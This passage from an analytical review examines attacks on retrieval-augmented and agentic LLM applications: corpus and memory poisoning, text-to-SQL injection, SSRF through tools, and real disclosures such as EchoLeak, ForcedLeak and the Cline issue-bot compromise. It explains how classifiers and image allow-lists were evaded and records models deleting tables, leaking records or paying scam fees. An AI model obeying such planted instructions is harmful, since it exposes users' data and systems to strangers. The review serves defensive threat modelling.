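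Another way around the problem is to change what the user asks. In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker can append text to another person's query before it reaches the application, for instance through a compromised browser plugin or a server that relays requests. The appended text contains a question the attacker chose and a command to answer it. The attacker has already planted five passages that support a false answer to that question. Because the altered query resembles those passages, the search finds them whatever the user originally asked.

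The attack succeeded in 89 to 100 per cent of cases across the three question sets and eight open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It appears to need both the planted text and the altered query. A comparison attack that only planted passages, with no particular question in mind, succeeded in at most 8 per cent of cases, and one that only altered the query succeeded in at most 22 per cent. The prompt was deliberately plain and had no safeguards, so the figures describe an undefended application. In the same tests, five PoisonedRAG texts per question succeeded in 77 to 100 per cent of cases, so the 2024 attack still worked on models released a year or more later.

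PIDP-Attack makes the application answer a question that the user didn't ask. An employee who asks about parental leave and is told who supposedly directed *Inception* (the paper's example) would probably notice. An attacker who controls a server on the path between user and application may also be able to read or replace whole requests, which would be a more serious threat than planting passages.

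### What each attack assumes

The success rates are comparable only if the attackers start with similar advantages, and they don't.

| Attack | Change to the corpus | Knowledge of the question | Knowledge of the retriever | Control of the victim's query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Insert only | Yes | None in the basic version; full access in the other | None |
| CorruptRAG | Insert only | Yes, and the correct answer | None | None |
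| ToxicRAG | Insert only | Yes; a model supplies the accepted answer | None | None |
| Phantom | Insert only | Only the trigger | Full access | None |
| PIDP-Attack | Insert only | None | None | Can append text |

All five attackers can add texts but can't change or delete existing ones. Some other attacks assume more access. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, mention one called The Silent Saboteur that edits relevant documents. Because true passages weakened the attacks in the benchmark so much, being able to remove them should help an attacker. One of the three handbook editors could replace the paragraph on parental leave, and the assistant would find no other version. Insert-only experiments may therefore underestimate what people with editing rights can do.

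An attacker needs to anticipate the substance of a question more than its exact words. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions after planting their texts, the attack still worked in most cases. An outsider can guess that employees of any large company will ask about leave, expenses and passwords. Conversations are harder to target. The benchmark's attacks became less effective when the software rewrote each query using the earlier turns, because the rewritten query matched the planted text less closely.

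CorruptRAG's attacker must also know the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues consider this practical because the attacker can ask the application beforehand, although they also assume that the attacker cannot query its language model. Anyone can look up a public fact, but if the answer is an internal policy, the requirement would favour attackers who are employees or customers with access to the assistant.

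Access to the retriever, by contrast, added little when the attacker knew the question. PoisonedRAG's version with full access scored 97, 94 and 90 per cent on the three sets with PaLM 2, no better than the version that copied the question. Retriever access becomes important for an attack like Phantom, which has no question to copy.

### Do these studies assume the hard part?

These success rates apply only once the attacker has write access, and getting it may be the hard part. *ToxicRAG* assumes such access and does not evaluate whether deployments grant it. Much of the field makes the same assumption. Xu and colleagues count 64 works mainly about attacks, and in 42 of them the attacker starts by planting or altering content before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 works on defences intervene mainly at that stage.

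Zhang and colleagues point out that many corpora draw on pages that anyone can edit, such as those on Wikipedia and Reddit. Zou and colleagues add that an attacker could publish fake news, host a website, or be an insider at the company that owns the corpus. They cite an earlier study's estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. An attacker would need only a small fraction of those documents, since one to five texts are enough to target a question.

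The reply shows that write access exists in some places, but not how often an attempt to use it succeeds. In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers added their texts to their own copy of a 2018 snapshot, so no volunteer editor had the chance to remove them. They also cut the articles into passages of 100 words. A PoisonedRAG text fits into one passage, but a ToxicRAG document of 220 words would end up in three, and the search might return the false claim without the story that makes it convincing. Working on private copies leaves part of the attack untested, but there is a good ethical reason for it, and *ToxicRAG* states that its researchers submitted nothing to a public search engine or a live corpus.

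The chance that a planted text changes an answer is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(the text gets into the corpus and stays there) × P(it changes the answer, given that it is there).

These experiments measure only the second factor. For the first, the papers that propose the attacks offer examples and one borrowed estimate, and the sceptic gives no figures. Data are missing on the share of deployed applications that outsiders can write to, and on the share of planted texts that survive moderation, copying and later clean-ups.

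For a stranger, the first factor ranges from close to zero for the three-editor handbook to close to one for the inboxes, ignoring spam filtering. Nearly all the uncertainty about inboxes therefore lies in the second factor, which these studies measured with short factual questions over encyclopaedia articles and web pages. The experiments don't show how well the figures carry over to a mailbox, where a search may return several genuine messages on the same subject or none.

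## What can an attacker do by typing into the application?

The attacks in the previous section all begin with a planted text. An attacker who can't plant one can usually still type a question, because the application exists to answer questions. User-input injection therefore requires less of the attacker than any other attack. The attacker needs only an ordinary account, or no account if the website is public.

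An attack typed into the application also does the least damage when the application is simple. Suppose the invented company's assistant searches only the HR handbook, has the same rights as the employee using it, and deletes each conversation when it ends. An employee tells it to ignore its instructions and confirm that parental leave lasts two years. If the model complies, only that employee sees the false answer. The employee could already open the handbook, and the company's policy hasn't changed.

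Even then, some harm can reach other people. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines data agents, which answer questions about an organisation's data by writing and running database queries and programs. In one example, a user asks the agent to compare every customer with every similar customer. The agent matches a table of 30 million rows against itself and runs out of memory. The user has broken no rule, but colleagues may be unable to use the database. In another example, a user is allowed to see tax totals but not individual records. The user asks for the total over all regions, then for the total without the North region, which has only one taxpayer. Both queries are allowed, but subtracting the second total from the first reveals that taxpayer's private figure.

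The damage can be much larger if the application has more rights than its user, or if it stores what the user typed and reads it again while serving someone else.

### A chatbot with the run of the database

Many applications let people question a database in ordinary language. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a test website for job advertisements with such a chatbot, using LangChain, a library that connects language models to other software. When a visitor asks for the five best-paid jobs in London, LangChain sends the model the question and a description of the database's tables. The model writes an SQL query. LangChain runs the query and adds the results to the prompt, and the model then writes an answer.

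The visitor has no account on the database, but the chatbot does, and in this test its account could read every table and run any type of command. Any query the model wrote ran with those rights, no matter who had asked for it. The attacker didn't need to know SQL. When the researchers asked in plain English for the contents of the users table, the model wrote the query and the chatbot returned names, email addresses and phone numbers. They also changed another user's phone number and deleted the whole table. All three attacks worked in 30 out of 30 attempts on GPT-3.5.

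These requests hardly count as injection, since the developer's prompt hadn't forbidden them. The researchers then added restrictions to the prompt. One was an instruction to write only queries that read data. The model refused a blunt order to ignore it, but a longer message with an invented record of the same command succeeding got the table deleted every time. Another restriction gave the visitor's ID number and instructed the model to return only that visitor's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a row belonging to both users, which found nothing. User 1 then claimed to be user 2 and got the address. Both bypasses also worked on the six other models in the study, including GPT-4.

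Parameterised queries prevent ordinary SQL injection, but they don't solve this problem because the model writes the command itself. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into SQL, still lists them as a countermeasure, along with read-only access and checks on the output. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, consider parameterised queries necessary but insufficient once the model generates the structure of the query. Read-only access would have protected the table and the phone number in Pedro and colleagues' test, but the attacker could still have copied everyone's details.

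### Do these attacks still work?

The success rates on GPT-3.5 are now mainly of historical interest. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in 2026 without success, although they didn't try to improve the wording. They instead measured a different attack that exploits the same difference between the application's rights and the user's.

Their test application, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts. Its model has one tool, which fetches whatever web address the model supplies. The tool runs on a machine that also hosts an administration service, which accepts requests only from that machine. An outsider can't contact the service directly, but the tool can. The attacker types a message that claims special authority and asks the assistant to fetch an address on the service. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send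 requests that the attacker couldn't send directly.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran four versions on seven models in April 2026. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts.

| Model | Find out which services are running | Read user records | Change or delete records | Change records when the service returns no reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
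| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same in every row, so whether a company with this flaw was exposed would have depended on which model it had chosen. Refusals also didn't correspond to the harm involved, since Gemini never helped to find running services but changed or deleted records every time. Adding a list of permitted addresses to the prompt, with an instruction to refuse all others, stopped these four attacks on every model.

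The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are good evidence that both models resist these particular messages. But zero successes in 40 independent attempts on each model would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent, and an attacker can keep trying. These attempts weren't independent, because the researchers ran each set of ten in a single conversation, and Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the conversation went on.

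A model's ability to spot attacks may also help little when the request looks innocent. Many data agents connect to the database through one shared account, which can read far more than most of their users are allowed to. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for a data dictionary with sample rows from every tax table, and the agent opens a restricted table and returns taxpayers' personal records. The same request would be legitimate from someone with the right permissions, but the database can't distinguish that person from this user because both requests come through the shared account.

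Their team ran 3,075 tests on six data agents, including the commercial services Databricks Genie and BigQuery. They looked for eight weaknesses, including the over-privileged connection. Every system had at least five of them, and each weakness appeared in at least three systems. Another weakness was keeping rules only in the prompt. An attacker can submit complex requests until the accumulated results crowd the rules out of the model's limited context, then repeat a query that the agent refused at the start.

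At least one public report comes from outside the laboratory. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, Sumit Shah described in November 2025 how a company's public chatbot gave him other customers' email and delivery addresses. The chatbot passed any order number it received to a lookup function that never checked whose order it was. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, so he could work through them. The missing check is an old and common flaw in web applications. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model usually carries an attacker's request to an existing weakness like this one, rather than creating a new one.

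### Running programs that the model wrote

Some applications run programs that the model writes, as well as queries. If a user asks a data agent for a chart, the model might write a short Python program, which the application then runs. If the program runs on the company's server without isolation, it has all the rights of the application. It can read the application's files, including any passwords in them, and contact other machines on the network. A user who can steer the model can then run their own programs on the server, which security specialists call remote code execution. This is potentially worse than a hostile SQL query, because a database restricts a query to what the account permits, even if the account permits a lot.

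Developers can also run model output as code without meaning to. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that passed the model's reply to Jinja2, a template engine, which fills in the blanks in a page and evaluates any expressions it finds there. The attacker asked the model to reply with an expression that starts an operating-system command, and the server ran it.

They also cite a 2024 study in which Tong Liu and colleagues looked for routes from a user's input, through the model, to functions that execute code. The study reported 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks for building applications on language models, and 11 of the vulnerabilities received entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Careful developers can therefore inherit the problem from the tools they build on, though the count doesn't measure how often attackers have used it. *Reimagining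 Text-to-SQL* treats isolation as mandatory wherever an agent can execute Python.

### When the application keeps what somebody typed

An attack that would otherwise affect only the attacker can reach other people if the application stores the model's reply. In 2024, Johann Rehberger got DeepSeek's chat assistant to output web code, which the browser ran instead of displaying it as text. The code could read the login token of whoever was viewing the reply, which in a private chat is the person who typed the request. But Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that an application might save such a reply in a ticket or report, and the code would then run in the browser of the next person to open it.

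The job website in Pedro and colleagues' study stored text in a more ordinary way, by letting users post advertisements. The researchers put an instruction in one job's description. When another user asked about the available jobs, the chatbot read the description and answered that there were none. The attack worked every time on a version of the chatbot limited to one query per question, and 60 per cent of the time on a version that could run several.

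The second version allowed a more serious attack. The researchers wrote a job description that made the chatbot replace a user's email address with the attacker's, which would let the attacker take over the account. The chatbot then answered the user's original question and left the hostile advertisement out of its answer. The attack succeeded in all 30 attempts on GPT-3.5, but the researchers couldn't reproduce it on GPT-4. It combined both conditions, because the database delivered the attacker's text to another user's conversation and the chatbot's excessive rights let it change the email address. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent summarising products reads a hostile description and deletes the table.

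Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested stored text on their newer set of models by planting a concert review containing an instruction to fetch the user records. When another user asked about the concert, Llama 3.3 fetched and displayed the records in 6 of 10 attempts and gpt-oss-120b in 5. The other five models never did. When the prompt included the list of permitted addresses, gpt-oss-120b never displayed the records, but Llama did in all 10 attempts. The researchers conclude that the stricter prompt made the attack on Llama worse. However, the review in that test also included a new, false announcement that the list had been extended, which could account for some or all of the rise.

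A website that accepts advertisements or reviews gives its users write access, which a developer should notice when listing the application's sources. An agent's memory is easier to overlook because it has no form for users to fill in.

### Poisoning a memory with questions alone

Some agents save each user's query and the model's reasoning about it as a record in memory. When a new query arrives, the software finds the records with the most similar queries and puts them in the prompt as worked examples. Earlier attacks on such memories, including AgentPoison, assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can poison the memory by asking questions, an attack they call MINJA.

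In the medical example, the attacker wants every query about patient A to return patient B's data, so that A may receive B's prescription. The ideal false record would pair an ordinary question about A with reasoning that leads to B. Only the agent can write records, so the attacker has to get the agent to write this one.

Bridging steps are lines of reasoning that connect the question to the wrong patient by stating that A's data is now stored under B. To make the agent produce them, the attacker adds an indication prompt to the question, a short note that makes the same false claim. The agent accepts the claim, looks up B, and saves the exchange.

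This first record isn't very useful, because its query still contains the note and so looks unlike the questions other people ask. The attacker therefore asks again with a slightly shorter note. The software can now retrieve the record it has just saved, and the model imitates the reasoning in it. The researchers call this progressive shortening. After four or five rounds the note is gone, while the reasoning in the record still leads to B:

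(question about A + full note) → (question about A + shorter note) → … → (question about A)

The final record looks like any other question about patient A. When another user asks about A, the software is likely to retrieve that record as a worked example, and the model repeats the switch.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on three agents. For each row below, they chose nine pairs, such as two patients or two products, and sent 10 or 15 attack queries per pair, mixed with 30 or 50 harmless queries from other users.

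| Agent and data | Model | What the attack switches | Attack queries that left a false record, % | Later queries misdirected, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records (MIMIC-III) | GPT-4 | Patient | 95.6 | 57.0 |
| Medical records (eICU) | GPT-4 | Medication | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | Product | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | Product | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | Answer | 100 | 68.9 |
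| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | Answer | 100 | 68.9 |

On average, the attack left a false record in 98.2 per cent of attempts and misdirected a later query in 76.8 per cent. The agents answered queries unrelated to the chosen patient or product almost as well as before, except on the multiple-choice questions, where performance fell by 10 percentage points. The shopping agent saved only tasks that it had completed to the user's satisfaction, but this rule offers little protection when the user is the attacker.

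The agents' memories were nearly empty at the start of these tests, with four records in the medical agent and none in the others. In a separate test on three pairs per data set, the researchers raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, and success fell from 69 to 31 per cent on MIMIC-III but stayed above 80 per cent on eICU and in the shopping agent. They suggest that questions about patients in MIMIC-III are short and similar, so harmless records compete with the false ones. True passages similarly weakened the attacks on document collections. A hospital's agent would soon hold far more than 100 records, and these experiments don't show how well MINJA would work there.

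Screening the queries was difficult. When told exactly what kind of switch to look for, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 attack queries on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 in the shopping agent. When told to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the 135 shopping agent attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on MIMIC-III.

### Poisoning a memory with one message

MINJA takes many queries, so a limit on each user's activity might slow it down. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one message. It attacks MemoryOS and MemGPT, two systems that save an agent's conversations and retrieve the relevant ones later. The message has two parts. The first, the anchor, is a long passage full of words on a subject such as health, so that the system retrieves it when somebody asks about that subject. The second, the command, is a short string that makes the model produce an output the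 attacker has chosen.

Commands in plain language failed every time. The saved message turns up at an unpredictable place in a long prompt, surrounded by other conversations, and its influence is too weak. The researchers therefore used a computer search to find a string that works almost anywhere. Let Cᵢ,ₚ(c) be sample prompt i with the string c inserted at position p, and let y be the output the attacker wants. The search looks for the string that minimises

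L(c) = the average, over i and p, of −log P(y | Cᵢ,ₚ(c)),

which means the string that makes y as likely as possible across all the sample prompts and positions.

As with planted documents, the overall success rate is the product of two rates:

| System | Message retrieved, % | Chosen output, once retrieved, % | Overall success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 46.5 | 76.6 | 35.6 |
| MemGPT | 37.2 | 48.6 | 18.1 |

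These figures are averages across subjects, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, produced the answers. The effect faded with use. MemoryOS retrieved the message for 61 per cent of first questions on the subject, but for only 35 per cent over the first 50 questions. With real conversations in the memory instead of synthetic ones, overall success on the first question was 46 per cent for health and 41 per cent for finance.

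To find the string for the single-message attack, an attacker needs the model's internal parameters, which can be downloaded for an open model but not for a closed one. A string that worked on the 7-billion-parameter model had no effect on the 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Searching on two sizes at once raised success after retrieval to 37 and 64 per cent on those two models, but a string built for two model families failed completely on a third. Tian and colleagues also designed the attack for systems that save conversations word for word, and left systems that rewrite or summarise them to future work. They chose an insult and a refusal to answer as the output, which was responsible but does not show how well the attack would produce believable false advice.

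### How much depends on shared memory?

If each user has a separate memory, MINJA's false record can mislead only the person who created it, as in the harmless case at the start of this section. Dong and colleagues state that their only assumption about the agent is that all users share a memory. They describe this as common because agents benefit from records of many different tasks, and they cite research systems and ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as examples. The ChatGPT example looks weak because the setting's name suggests training a model rather than retrieving one person's notes for another.

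Dong and colleagues also point out that an attacker could get around separate memories by hijacking somebody's account. But that attacker is no longer an ordinary user, and can probably do worse things with the account than ask misleading questions. Dong and colleagues recommend separate memories to developers, but didn't test them.

The dependence is less explicit in *InjecMEM*. Tian and colleagues write that "benign users" later retrieve the poisoned message, but their main experiments don't compare a shared store with separate ones. MemoryOS also keeps a profile of its user, which suggests it was designed for one person. With separate stores, a typed message would come back only to its sender. The researchers also describe an attack in which a compromised tool returns an email containing the hostile text and the agent saves it in the victim's own memory. That attack would work without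 sharing, but the attacker is no longer typing into the application.

The danger from an attacker who only types depends on whether the application carries text from one user to another. Both memory and uploads can do this. Wang and colleagues include an attack in which a user uploads a file with misleading content and asks the data agent to convert it and add it to the organisation's data. Other analysts later use that content without knowing where it came from.

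In the invented company, only the three editors can write to the handbook. Suppose the developer gives the first version of the assistant a shared memory so that it can reuse answers that worked well. The other 1,997 employees have not been granted write access to anything, but each of them can now put text into a colleague's prompt by asking questions. The number of reachable writers rises from 3 to 2,000, as it did when the company connected the wiki. If the developer gives each employee a separate memory instead, the number stays at 3, not counting the person who is asking. The handbook's permissions are the same in both designs, so a threat model based on permissions alone would not show the difference. The threat model also has to include what the application saves and whose questions can retrieve it.

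## What can a stranger do by sending or publishing content?

A stranger with no account at the invented company can reach its assistant through an open channel, such as an employee's inbox, but can't see the assistant's answers. To steal data, the stranger also needs a way to get it out of the company. Researchers have found such a way in several commercial products.

### An email to a Copilot user

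Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but in June 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that anyone who could email an employee could steal data through it. They named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked.

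The attacker first sends an email, which can come from any address. Microsoft screened incoming text with classifiers that look for prompt injection. To get past them, the researchers worded their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot.

The email then stays in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question that retrieves it. An attacker can't know what that question will be, so the researchers wrote a very long email that the software would split into passages. They divided it into sections on different subjects, including staff onboarding, common HR questions and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions under each heading. The search compares passages with the question by meaning, so the email could match many different questions, and Copilot did retrieve it for questions on various topics. In the invented company, an employee who asked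 about parental leave would be a likely victim.

Retrieval put the email in the same prompt as the private material Copilot had found for the employee. The email's instructions directed the model to pick the most sensitive item in the prompt and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. Ravia calls this an LLM scope violation, meaning text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it. Copilot was a confusable deputy, in David C's term, because it had permission to read the data and the email's author did not.

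The data leaves when some program requests that address. Copilot normally removed outside links from its replies, but it missed links in a less common format. A link would still have needed a click, so the researchers had the model produce an image, which a browser fetches automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from a list of trusted domains, but one of those domains hosted a Teams service that could fetch other addresses. The browser therefore contacted this Microsoft service, which delivered the secret to the attacker. The email also contained an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source.

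Ravia calls the attack zero-click because the victim doesn't have to follow a link, but it works only after the victim asks Copilot something. It can then reach only what is in the model's context, such as the conversation so far and the documents Copilot has retrieved. The researchers demonstrated the full chain but gave no success rate.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, dates the public disclosure to 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* notes that customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft reported no known exploitation, and Ravia wrote that Aim knew of no affected customers. Outsiders can't easily check whether anyone exploited the flaw, because much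 of the evidence would be in Microsoft's logs.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions telling the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, there was no public evidence of victims.

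### A form on a company's website

An attacker doesn't need an employee's email address if the company has a public form. Salesforce sells software for managing customer records. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's website and saves each submission as a lead, a record of a possible customer. Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies build AI agents that work with those records.

Noma Security reported an attack on this combination to Salesforce in July 2025 and made it public that September (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack, ForcedLeak, affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. The attacker wrote instructions in the form's description field, which holds about 42,000 characters according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). The attack took effect only when an employee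 asked the agent about that lead.

*ForcedLeak* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the planted text, which looked like a short list of questions. The list included a harmless question about mixing colours and a request for the email addresses of the company's leads. The last item was an instruction to end the reply with an image whose web address contained those email addresses. As in EchoLeak, the data could then leave when the employee's browser tried to display the image.

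Salesforce also restricted where images could come from, but an attacker could have used an expired domain to get around the restriction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses. Salesforce said the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products. The reports describe data that attackers could have taken, but no known theft.

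Those measures stop data from leaving, but a sales form, like an inbox, has to accept text from strangers. A hostile visitor could presumably still try to distort what the agent tells an employee about a lead, even if they could no longer get any data back.

### A bug report that could run commands

In both attacks, the stranger had to wait for an employee to ask a question. In early 2026, strangers could start an AI agent themselves by posting a bug report about Cline, an open-source coding tool with about five million installations.

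Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, a public bug report or request. On 21 December 2025 they set up an automated job in which Anthropic's Claude read new issues and responded to them. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives Cline's account of what followed. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, gives his in *Clinejection*. Together they show which settings mattered:

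| Setting | Cline's choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Event that starts the agent | A new issue | Nobody at Cline had to do anything |
| Users without write permission who may start it | Everyone | Any GitHub account was enough |
| Text that enters the prompt | The issue's title, among other details | The attacker could write directly to the model |
| Tools | Shell commands, file editing and web access | The model could run programs |
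| Rights over the repository | Read the code, write to issues | The agent couldn't change Cline's code directly |

On GitHub, maintainers give write permission, the right to change a project's code, to people they trust. The add-on that connected Claude to GitHub has a setting that lists the users who may start the agent without this permission. Cline had set it to an asterisk, which means everyone. With a narrower setting, a stranger could still have opened an issue, but doing so wouldn't have started the agent.

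This setting controls who can start the agent, but not whose text it reads. If a maintainer asks the agent to look into a stranger's issue, the stranger's words still enter the prompt. This happened when a developer asked Cursor about a malicious Jira ticket. With the restriction, an attacker must wait for a trusted person to start the agent, and that person may notice something odd. The damage then depends on the agent's tools and rights. Rizwan writes that Cline's combination was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

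Even so, the agent had only limited rights over the repository. Khan worked out how an attacker could get from there to Cline's published software:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title resembles an error message and recommends installing a helper program.
2. Claude installs the program. An installation script runs at once, before the model can inspect it, and the attacker now controls the temporary machine on which the agent is working.
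3. That machine shares a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version. Existing files in the cache can't be overwritten, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones when the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. The attacker fills it with junk and then adds hostile files under the names that the nightly job expects.
4. The nightly job loads those files, and the attacker's code steals the credentials for publishing Cline. They work for the main version as well as the test version.

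Khan tried the first two steps on his own copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the command in every attempt. A slightly later model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all the typed attacks that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried. These results don't conflict, because the models and attacks differ, and a model that resists one kind of request may still carry out another. Khan's text resembled a routine repair and didn't claim special authority.

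Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February, removing the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong one for npm, a registry from which developers install software. On 17 February someone used the credential that was still active to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

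That version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, but was otherwise unchanged. It was available for about eight hours, and Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, counted about 4,000 downloads. Rizwan reports that nobody accessed user data and that an audit found no other unauthorised releases. An attacker with the same access could have sent malicious software to thousands of developers.

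The thief probably got the credential through prompt injection. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that looked like traces of his own published attack tool. He called the issue-reading agent the most obvious way in, but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that somebody found Khan's test before he published his findings and used the injection to steal the credentials. Rizwan explains how the flaw exposed the credentials but doesn't identify the issue that the thief used.

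### Instructions on the open web

A stranger can send a chosen target instructions in an email or a bug report. They can also publish instructions on a web page and wait for any AI system that visits. Researchers can search for the published attempts because the pages are public.

Google published the results of one such search in April 2026. The search covered Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages but leaves out most social media. Software looked for typical injection phrases, Google's Gemini model checked whether each one was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the phrase matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

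The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to make AI systems recommend a business, and attempts to keep those systems away. One site tried to lure them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data and others tried to delete files, but these attempts were crude. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, it found 32 per cent more malicious cases in the February 2026 snapshot than in the November 2025 snapshot. Google didn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or thousands.

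Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, do give counts. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, for nearly 4,000 phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, which is about one page in 124,000. They also worked out who had put them there:

| Who added the text | Injections | Pages | Sites |
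|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, such as people posting job advertisements | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Commenters and forum users | 220 | 127 | 81 |

All three groups are strangers to an application that reads these pages. Four-fifths of the injections came from people writing on their own sites, who needed no access to anyone else's. The number of injections overstates the number of authors, because a site's operator can add the same line to every page. For example, one templated request for an AI system to tell a story appeared on 1,463 pages across only two sites.

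Many of the people who wrote these injections were trying to protect their sites. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to detect AI visitors, and about 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. The most common template was a request for random numbers.

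The intent behind a prompt injection can be hard to judge. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) describes ten examples that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites, in places such as page metadata, code comments and invisible text. One included a PayPal link and an instruction to send $5,000. Another contained a command to delete what may have been a backup folder, and others were requests for a secret key or a donation. But one was a request for a poem about corn, another was an instruction to repeat the word "cows", and a third was labelled "AI funnies". Sewani concludes that attackers are using indirect injection as a weapon. The examples show that people publish such text, but not that any AI system obeyed it.

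The lists also overlap, so adding up their totals would count some sites twice. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already described the PayPal site in March 2026. It also described what Unit 42 believes is the first known attempt to get a scam past an AI system that reviews advertisements. The page sold "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained hidden text claiming that a compliance team had approved the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed system.

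All these counts probably miss the most careful attackers. Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Forcepoint searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but the EchoLeak email was worded like ordinary advice to an employee. Web scans also can't reach inboxes, private tickets or sales records.

### What happens when models read these pages

Khodayari and colleagues tested how often models follow instructions injected into web pages, running 5,200 trials across 13 models. The highest rate was 8 per cent, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept more of its original structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent, close to what Ye and colleagues measured on most models for a plain fake command.

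Even at 8 per cent, an agent that read pages at random would obey an injection about once in every 1.5 million pages, and the injection would often be a prank or an attempt to protect the site. But agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker can try to steer them to a particular site.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes one such attempt. The attacker built a website that looked like documentation for a Python library and filled it with keywords to rank highly in searches. Hidden text presented a $3 developer licence as the fix for an error message. An agent looking for help with a programming problem could find the page and treat the payment as part of its task.

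Zscaler, a security company, gave a test agent tools for browsing and making payments, with no spending limit and no real money. It ran the agent with 26 models, and 4 of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models will therefore pay under these conditions, but the 15 per cent that did is not an estimate for agents in use, because Zscaler chose which models to include and doesn't say how many times it ran each one. Its agent also had broad freedom to decide which tools to use, while a deployed agent might need a person's approval before spending.

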